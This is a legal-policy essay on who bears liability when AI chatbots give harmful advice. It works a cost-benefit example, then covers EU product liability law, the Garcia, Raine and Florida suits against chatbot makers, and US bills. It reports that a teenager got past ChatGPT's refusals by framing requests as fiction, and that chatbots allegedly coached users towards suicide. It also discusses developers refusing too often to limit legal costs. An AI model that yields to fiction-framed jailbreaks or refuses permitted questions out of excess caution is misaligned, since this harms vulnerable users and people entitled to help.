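The American judge Learned Hand put the test for a single precaution into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

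Suppose a clinic's staff consult an AI character that plays a psychiatrist, hosted by a platform and running on a developer's model. Each year there is a 10% chance that its advice leads one of the clinic's patients to stop taking lithium and have a severe relapse, which costs $500,000. (All figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 a year. The clinic could have a psychiatrist check every medication change for $20,000 a year. The platform could filter instructions about medication for $400,000, and the developer could retrain and retest its model for $3 million. If this clinic's patients were the only people at risk, only the clinic's check would be worth its cost.

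But the filter and the retraining would protect other people too. Suppose the same advice causes relapses on all four routes:

| Route | Relapses a year | Expected loss | Cheapest precaution on that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed product | 3 | $1.5 million | The startup's filter, $400,000 |
| Workplace use in ten clinics | 1 | $500,000 | The clinics' checks, $200,000 in total |
| Shared character | 2 | $1 million | The platform's filter, $400,000 |
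| Private request | 10 | $5 million | The developer's retraining, $3 million |

Suppose the checks and filters stop every relapse on their own routes, and retraining stops 80% of relapses everywhere. On the private route, where people use the chatbot alone at home, retraining prevents $4 million of harm at a cost of $3 million, so the developer has a duty to do it. Without the private requests, retraining would prevent only $2.4 million of harm on the other three routes combined, and the developer could reasonably leave the work to the businesses downstream.

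Once the developer has retrained the model, the startup's expected loss falls to $300,000, which is less than its filter costs. The platform's falls to $200,000 and each clinic's to $10,000, so their precautions are no longer worth the money either. All of them could then cite the retraining in their defense. On these figures, that is the efficient result. In practice, nobody knows the figures so precisely, and a clinic that stops checking prescriptions because it trusts the model could miss errors introduced by the next update.

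The cost of a precaution includes the value of the useful answers it prevents. If retraining made the model refuse to help 100,000 worried people, each of whom would have got an answer worth $20, the lost $2 million would raise the cost of retraining to $5 million. That is more than the $4 million it saves on the private route, but less than the $6.4 million it saves on all four. The developer's duty would then depend on whether the others had already acted.

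Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually hear only about what a reasonable company would have done. But the example shows which evidence matters, such as how many people use the model in this role and how often it gives the dangerous answer. A developer that runs the chatbot itself holds most of that evidence.

A simpler rule is to assign liability according to who controlled what went wrong. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the open-source project Drupal proposes that developers answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He supports open-weight models, and this rule suits their developers, who cannot recall a model after publishing it. The rule also divides responsibility more sensibly than blaming whoever is richest. But it does not settle how to divide liability when several people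 each controlled part of what went wrong.

### The EU's new product liability law

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It is unclear how many will meet it. Someone harmed in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a company under the directive itself, though judges there must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can.

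Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A chatbot may come under the new rules soon, because replacing the model behind its interface could well be a substantial modification, and the European Union treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change.

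One recital in the directive could make it harder for patients to win claims, because it classes software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue the same about its chatbot's advice on lithium. The better view is that a chatbot generates its answer for one person by running software, and the directive expects manufacturers to design software so that it does not behave dangerously. No court has decided the question, and many claims about chatbots depend on it.

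A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

On the four routes, the directive would probably work like this:

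- **Marketed product.** The startup is the manufacturer. The developer is liable too if its model was a defective component that made the product defective, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. The developer escapes if it proves that the startup's design or instructions caused the defect.
- **Workplace use.** The vendor of the general assistant is the manufacturer. The clinic's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor may be able to recover some of it from the clinic afterwards. The clinic answers separately under national negligence law.
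- **Shared character.** The platform is probably the manufacturer if it supplies the chatbot that plays the character. A hobbyist who earns nothing is unlikely to be one.
- **Private request.** The company that runs the chatbot is the manufacturer, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the patient was also at fault.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A system prompt that makes a general assistant act as a psychiatrist could meet this test without any retraining. But a developer that sells access to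 its model for others to build on would struggle to claim it did not foresee such changes.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a startup builds such a model into a product it sells, the startup, rather than the volunteers who made the model, is liable for the model's defects.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties could therefore help a patient win compensation. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult,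 the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A job applicant whom a chatbot ranked last because of her name has no claim, because discrimination alone does not count. A tenant who loses money by following a chatbot's legal advice has no claim either. Both would need another basis in national law.

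In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence claims involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the Parliament made little progress towards agreement. A claim against a clinic that used a chatbot carelessly therefore still depends on each country's ordinary rules of proof, even when a claim against the chatbot's manufacturer does not.

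### Garcia and the question of what a product is

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She said some of the characters had presented themselves as therapists.

In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that it was substantially involved in integrating its technology into the app. Both decisions were only about whether the claims could proceed, and none of the allegations had yet been proved. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January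 2026, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that this was before the court reached the merits.

The distinction between design and ideas is as unclear as the EU's distinction between software and information. The sentence "stop taking your lithium" looks like an idea, but the lack of a filter to catch it looks like a design decision. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), American courts now tend to look at particular features, including safeguards, warnings and foreseeable misuse, without deciding whether all software is a product. This favours lawyers who can describe bad advice as a missing feature, probably rightly, because developers can change features.

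### Raine and the user who got past the safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide and isolated him from his family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused a teenager's death by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, whose terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from getting around its safeguards. His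 parents say that he got past refusals by claiming to be writing a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea by offering to help with fiction.

The misuse argument seems weak as a complete defence. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can foresee that distressed teenagers will break its terms. The method this teenager used to do so was well known, and if ChatGPT itself suggested it, it is hard to call its use unforeseeable. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The argument could do more to reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, but a jury may be reluctant to put much blame on a suicidal 16-year-old.

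Causation is a better argument for OpenAI. Courts have traditionally been slow to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and the user's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals help OpenAI's case but do not settle it, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then say something dangerous.

No court had decided any of this by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. In February, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court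 Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The question of blame changes when the user harms someone else. Three federal suits in Florida concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company. OpenAI cannot blame the victims for misusing ChatGPT, but it has a stronger argument that someone else caused the harm, because the gunman chose to kill them.

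### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines consumer protection claims with negligence, strict liability for design and for missing warnings, and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole). The state argues that OpenAI had to warn people about dangers even when they used ChatGPT for unintended purposes.

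For professional roles, the most useful part of Florida's complaint is about advertising. Florida cites social media posts that present ChatGPT as a way to manage one's health care, and quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company that markets a chatbot this way will have trouble arguing that it could not foresee people treating the chatbot as a doctor.

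Florida's claim about design is less careful. The state has to identify a safer alternative, and one of its suggestions is a chatbot without "the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", which comes close to asking for the same product without the harm. It also lists the possible extinction of humanity among the risks of ChatGPT's design, and a jury would find it very hard to weigh that risk against benefits such as help with homework.

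OpenAI's side had the case moved to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court, Mealey's reported in September (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for an order to halt the development of new OpenAI models (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December. If a judge granted it, a suit about past harm would become a form of advance regulation, with one county court deciding what a national company may build.

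### Bills that would move the blame

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would change who is liable for harm caused by AI. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for unsafe design or missing warnings. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The RISE Act would instead protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client, provided the developer publishes certain information about the model and its limits.

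The RISE Act would put most of the clinic's losses on the clinic. That makes sense if the psychiatrist can judge the advice, but much less sense if only the developer could have found the fault. The Act would not protect the developer when a patient uses the chatbot alone. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm involving an AI it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

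### Does liability make advance rules unnecessary?

Relying on liability is attractive because nobody has to predict every role a model might play. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows better than a regulator how to do so. This works only if the injured person can prove the case, have it resolved in reasonable time, and find a defendant who can pay.

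Injured people and their families have the hardest time proving a claim. The clinic's patient may not know that a chatbot was involved, and the family of someone who used a chatbot alone may not have the conversations. The EU's new rules on evidence should help, but only after claimants have found enough to make their claims plausible.

For some purposes, the delay in getting court rulings has so far been worse than a wrong ruling would have been. Garcia sued in October 2024 and settled fifteen months later, so the case gave other developers no ruling on what they should have done. The Raines have waited more than fifteen months for a trial. Developers replaced the models involved long ago, and a judgment about 2025 safeguards may be of limited use to people designing safeguards in 2027.

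A company has less incentive to prevent harm if it could not pay for all of it. Suppose a startup with assets of $1 million has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so the startup should buy the $400,000 filter. But it can never pay more than its $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and it saves money by not buying the filter. If the harm occurred and the startup went bankrupt, an injured family would have to compete with the startup's other creditors. The EU directive lets member states set up funds for victims whose defendants are insolvent, but does not require them to.

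Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. A model that ranks foreign names slightly lower may deny thousands of applicants an interview without any of them knowing. LawAI warns that relying heavily on liability may leave such groups undercompensated, along with people who can't afford a lawyer. A state can sue for many people at once, as Florida has, but it has to discover the harm first.

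These are good reasons to keep duties to test, record and report, but weaker reasons to regulate every use in advance, since liability can cover roles that no legislator thought of. Regulation and liability also support each other. Records that the law required a company to keep can prove a patient's case, and in the EU, courts can presume that a product was defective if it broke a safety rule.

### Would developer liability end general tools?

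Howard objected to California's SB 1047 on the grounds that liability would leave AI to companies with large legal teams, and this objection also applies to damages suits. A developer that had to pay for every harm that followed from anything its model wrote might block all questions about medicine, law and money, or stop offering the model to startups.

But few people propose that. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and even strict liability applies only if there is a defect. In the worked example, a developer that had retrained its model would have a good defence to a negligence claim over a relapse that still occurred. EU law is harsher because the developer's care is no defence, though a developer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove even that defence for some products.

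Insurance could spread the remaining cost. The relapses that retraining failed to prevent would cost $1.6 million a year, or 16 cents for each of 10 million users. Insurers count on claims being mostly independent, so they are much less comfortable covering a fault that injures thousands of people in the same week. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies. A large developer can cover its own losses, but a startup may not find a policy it can afford.

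A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has met certain conditions, would give startups more certainty. Its value to patients depends on the conditions. A developer could easily publish a document about a model's limits without making the model any safer. A better condition would be to run the kind of staged conversations suggested for licensing and fix the problems they reveal. The protection should also end once the developer learns of a dangerous fault and leaves it in place.

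These replies do not fully answer the objection. A patient who gets bad advice can sue, but the thousands who get good advice do not pay the developer extra for it, so a developer that looks only at its legal costs will refuse to answer too often. Judges can correct for this by considering the useful answers a precaution would block when they decide whether the developer should have taken it. They will need evidence of what those answers were worth, and the people who would have benefited are unlikely to be in court.
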